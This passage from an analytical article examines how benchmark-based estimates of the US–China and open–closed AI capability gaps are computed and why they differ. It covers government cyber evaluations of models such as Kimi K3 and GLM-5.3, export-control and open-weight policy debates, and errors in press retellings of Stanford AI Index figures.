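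AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the cyber gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April 2026. That month, two closed-weight models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber skills that AISI had recorded. It was unclear whether open-weight models would follow as quickly.

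The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the Arena's general text ranking. Axios concluded that America's commanding lead was "gone".

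A week later, the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published tests of harder skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In AISI's simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks involving weaknesses in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The institutes called the results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months, but the results rule out parity in these skills.

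In the newest estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, first among open-weight models in a cyber version of the ECI. It scored at the level closed-weight models had reached six or seven months earlier. That lag is near the top of AISI's range from July, but the tests differ, so it is weak evidence that the lag grew over the summer. GLM-5.3 was still capable despite trailing closed-weight models. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

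### The Bloomberg Intelligence percentages

Another series seems to show the US–China gap almost disappearing during 2026. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. The figure fell to 3% in October.

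The 3% figure comes from a note that the analyst Robert Lea published on 5 October. 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the underlying scores. On LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of Anthropic's score, which rounds to 3%.

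Unlike the Arena's percentages, this percentage doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero, but it can still make a difference near the top of a test look smaller than it is. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of full marks and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. The percentage also compares only the best model from each country, so it doesn't show how many American models were ahead of DeepSeek's, which ranked sixth. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

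China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% beside Stanford HAI's 2.7% for March. The two figures can't be joined in one trend, because Bloomberg's comes from LiveBench and Stanford's from Arena, which measure different things. Joining them would imply that the gap had not changed in seven months, while Bloomberg's series fell from about 15% early in the year to 3% over roughly the same period. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months. That is shorter than almost all of the measured estimates, and the article cites no test to support it.

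### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests alone can change a lag from two months to eight. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks, and on six of them V4 Pro also roughly matched Opus 4.6, with a higher score on four. It fell well behind on the other three:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
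|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |

CAISI weighted five skill areas equally, and two of these three tests were the only ones V4 Pro took in their areas, so the three together accounted for about half of the weight in its result. A reader could reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was close to the frontier for science questions and mathematics, but not for long programming tasks.

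PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests. Their questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them or adjust a model until it answers them well. Epoch AI likewise reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed-weight models on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public tests. If so, estimates from public benchmarks understate open-weight models' lag.

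Because PortBench is secret, outsiders cannot rerun it or look for flaws in it. CAISI built the test itself, had not yet described it in detail, and belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. Some of CAISI's precautions address these concerns. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, created the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro also trailed.

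The held-out tests were also harder, so secrecy may not explain all of the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on the three mathematics tests, so these newer tests left little room for a gap, as MMLU had in 2024. The hacking challenges in CTF-Archive are public, yet GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and V4 Pro only about 32%.

The measured lag also depends on which dates researchers compare. CAISI and AISI counted from the release of one model to the release of an equally capable one. Epoch AI's 2026 study averaged over every day, including the weeks when the best open-weight model was waiting for a successor. That method lengthens the lag, while Epoch AI's generous treatment of ties shortens it. Lags for a single model also depend on which model researchers choose. V4 Pro trailed by eight months in CAISI's tests, but GLM-5.2, released less than two months after CAISI published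 that result, trailed by six.

None of these methods fully accounts for unreleased models. The ECI covers only models with enough public results, and leading closed-weight developers do not always release their most capable systems. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for instance, is marked as unreleased in Epoch AI's data and has no ECI score. An open-weight model four months behind the best public model may therefore be further behind the best model overall.

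## How have the figures been used in debate?

Stanford HAI drew conclusions from the gaps in the chapter that reported them, writing that DeepSeek-R1 had "raised doubts" about American export controls and that AI companies lacked a technological advantage to protect them from rivals. The narrowing gaps also became part of the dispute over whether developers should release model weights. Many people in these debates argue about the gaps without citing the Index.

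### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier models. If the best Chinese model had almost caught up with the best American one by early 2025, the restrictions would seem to have failed. Stanford HAI commented on export controls soon after giving the gap figures, and cited DeepSeek's report that it had needed only a fraction of the usual hardware. CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, which summarizes an analysis by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, raises the same doubt about the restrictions, based on R1's performance and cost. Bansemer and Miller thought a shortage of computing power had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's technical improvements.

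Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, defended US chip export controls in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) without citing the Index. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but thought this would prove little, because a country with few chips can still devote enough of them to one flagship model. He compared such a country to a factory with few production lines, which can build a good product but not cheaply or in large numbers. He argued that the chip shortage limits how many companies can develop frontier models, how many experiments they run and how many customers they serve.

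Heim therefore argued that the American advantage lies in total computing power, which he put at roughly ten times China's. If AI systems come to work like remote employees, he argued, the country with ten times the computing power can employ about ten times as many. A chart in his article shows the US with 77% and China with 12%, which is closer to six times, though a sixfold lead would support the same argument.

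R1 was also a poor test of the controls. According to Heim, an error in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China the H800, a slightly modified chip that made DeepSeek's rise possible. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also breached the rules by producing about three million chip dies for Huawei, with the combined computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Whether Heim's forecast came true depends on the measure. R1 was already within five Arena points of the leader in February 2025, but by December no Chinese model had passed the ECI score of OpenAI's o3.

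Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, disputed that China had caught up. He directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an American research organization, and testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 8 April 2025, the day after the Index came out. He estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind and called export controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to Chinese parity.

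Fist's eight-month figure comes from a separate comparison, not from the Index. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a public leaderboard, and Sonnet had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, so the gap between the two releases was about six months. The comparison also uses V3 rather than the newer R1, which came much closer to the top of the Arena.

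By Fist's figures, training V3 took about 2,000 H800 chips for three months, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken about 20,000. He considered V3's low cost close to the normal trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. But at that rate, the cost falls only 2.5-fold in eight months, so a tenfold saving was about four times what the trend predicts. Export controls can hardly prevent a training run that needs only 2,000 chips. That favors Heim's view that the controls mainly limit the breadth of China's AI industry over Fist's view that they prevent parity.

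A year later, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese companies still had less computing power than their American competitors and were compensating with engineering. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Such methods weaken the effect of the export controls, but American companies can use them too, and they have more chips.

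Evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that China is short of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's present capacity. These figures compare two sites and do not measure the overall gap in computing power between the United States and China.

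*China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, uses China's chip shortage to argue for keeping export controls. It argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. The Council expected exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to help Chinese companies close the gap with leading American models. This claim is stronger than Heim's because it implies that the gap between models depends on chips. The Index cannot settle the disagreement, because judging the controls requires an estimate of how good Chinese models would have been without them.

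The American government tightened the controls in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from evading them by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of Horinger's capacity. BIS cited the risk of circumvention as its reason for the rule and did not mention how close Chinese models had come to American ones. The rule also abolished an export control category for AI model weights that the government had declined to enforce.

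### Open weights

If an open-weight model is almost as good as the best closed one, withholding the closed model's weights does little to keep its capabilities from others. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies made a related argument in the summer of 2026, when the US administration was considering whether to extend its scrutiny of new models to Chinese open-weight ones. They warned against "premature restrictions" on open weights and stressed the need to stay competitive. Some of them had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to people who run open-weight models.

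Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article that reports the companies' letter, cites the Index on the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as background to the debate on open weights. The Index's direct comparison of open and closed models would have helped the companies less, because closed models' lead had grown since August 2024.

James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, agrees with the instinct behind the letter but wants developers to also release their code and training data, or at least a thorough account of the data. He argues that people who have only the weights can run a model but cannot check how its developer built it or why it behaves as it does. He also objects to a few companies deciding who may use the most capable systems and at what price. These arguments would apply even if open-weight models were far behind closed ones.

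Scientific American used the figures more modestly. Its report on the 2025 Index said the gap between open and closed models had fallen from 8% to 1.7%, and quoted the view that open weights help anyone who cannot afford to build a model from scratch. That conclusion holds even if open models trail closed ones, as long as a good open-weight model is available.

Others argue that the United States should support open-weight models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND paper by Daniels and Dohmen (2026), recommends stronger support for American open models, incentives for permissive licenses and recalibrated export controls. Daniels and Dohmen worry that China will gain influence abroad as other countries adopt its technology.

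Fist made a similar case to Congress, citing more than 12 million downloads of DeepSeek's models against 24 million of Meta's. Large organizations may also be slow to replace the first model they adopt. He proposed federal prizes for open models and subsidized access to them for researchers and small firms. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* also cites downloads, but for the narrowing gap it cites Epoch AI rather than the Index. Many users choose a model because it is cheap or easy to adapt, so downloads are better evidence for this argument than benchmark gaps, and a wider gap at the frontier would not necessarily reduce China's influence.

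The opposite conclusion is that releasing weights becomes riskier as open models improve. Stanford HAI reported critics' fears of disinformation and bioweapons just before its comparison of open and closed models, but did not connect those fears with the narrowing gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that open weights create distinct risks, which tests designed for closed models miss. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

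Both conclusions can be right. Withholding weights delays public access to a capability by roughly the length of the lag, so it achieves less as the lag gets shorter. The danger of releasing a model depends on what that model can do, even if a closed model can do more. An open-weight model that trails by six months may still be able to attack widely used software, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. But a six-month delay may be worthwhile if software companies use it to find and fix flaws.

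An Arena percentage is a poor guide to either question because visitors to the site don't vote on dangerous skills. Kimi K3, for example, ranked near the top of the Arena in July 2026 but did far worse than the best American models in cyber tests by the British and American institutes.

### Cheap models and lasting advantages

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", investors' term for an advantage that protects a company from competitors. Stanford HAI wrote in 2025 that the convergence of the leading models had confirmed such predictions. It repeated the point more cautiously in the 2026 edition of the AI Index, describing convergence as "shifting competitive pressure toward cost, reliability, and domain-specific performance".

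The venture capital firm BOND reprinted the Index's chart of American and Chinese Arena scores in its 2025 report on AI trends, under a heading about China "catching up". The chart includes only the best model from each country in each month, so it shows that one Chinese company came close to the leader, but not that many companies could. This limits its use as evidence, alongside the 280-fold fall in price, that models are becoming interchangeable goods that companies can sell only by undercutting each other.

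The Index's own chart of scores by company suggests that few of them could in February 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek were within 23 points of Google, but xAI, fourth of the seven companies shown, was 97 points behind, and Mistral was 133. At those gaps, Google's model would be expected to win 64 of 100 matchups against xAI's and 68 against Mistral's. Stanford HAI also used the gap between the first and tenth models as evidence of convergence, but that gap is a poor measure of how close the companies are, because one company can have several models in the top ten.

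The case for convergence was stronger by March 2026, when xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of Anthropic. All four are American companies that can spend heavily on computing power. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so the convergence did not mean that a company with fewer resources could keep up.

The fall in price is even weaker evidence. It shows that companies can no longer charge 2022 prices for 2022 performance, but they may still be able to charge more for a better model. A company that regularly releases the best model can keep an advantage even if competitors match each release within months. The newsletter Interconnects reports that open models remain about six months behind the best closed ones. This is a lasting lead, but only for companies that keep paying to develop better models. Interconnects also described it as surprising that the lead had not grown,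 given how much more Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can spend on research. Their extra resources have apparently given them only a fairly small lead.

Countries and companies may also have advantages that model rankings do not measure. Heim described America's "true moat" as its capacity to deploy AI throughout the economy, which requires chips as well as good models. Landay pointed out that users of a closed service build up a history that they cannot easily take elsewhere, so they may stay even after a competitor offers an equally good model.

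### Errors in retelling

Some press reports changed what the figures meant. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* opens by claiming that the price of using "high-end" models had fallen from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Those prices were for GPT-3.5-level performance, which was no longer high-end by October 2024. The article gives the correct version further down. It also states that "the same models" had become cheaper to use, but the $0.07 price was for a newer Google model.

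Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* misreported the 17.5-point American lead on MMLU as meaning that American models "performed better 17.5% of the time". If 25% of the questions were answered correctly only by the American model and 7.5% only by the Chinese model, the gap would be 17.5 points, but the American model would have done better on 25% of the questions. The same article quotes an expert's warning that AI is very good at learning to do well on any given test, which is a better reason to be cautious about the gap.

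The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the American lead had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are from the end of 2023, not May, and the range leaves out the smallest of the four gaps, 13.5 points on MMMU. The article also compares gaps in points on fixed tests with a percentage gap on the Arena. The closest earlier equivalent is the Arena gap of 9.26% in January 2024, and the fall from that figure is much smaller.

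The Next Web contrasted this gap with American private investment in AI, which was 23 times China's, and asked whether China had found a way to compete without spending as much. It mentioned that the investment figures probably understate Chinese spending because they omit government funds. It ended by calling the performance gap "2.7% and shrinking", although the American lead had grown since February 2025.

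The United Nations University (UNU) made a different mistake with the 2026 Arena scores. Its *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* puts Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek within 25 points of one another. Stanford HAI had written that four companies were that close, then listed the scores of six, from 1,503 for Anthropic to 1,424 for DeepSeek. UNU may have read the two statements as one. The mistake left out most of the American lead over the two Chinese companies, since Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was 79 behind. Stanford HAI's list also omitted ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the highest-scoring Chinese model at 1,464.
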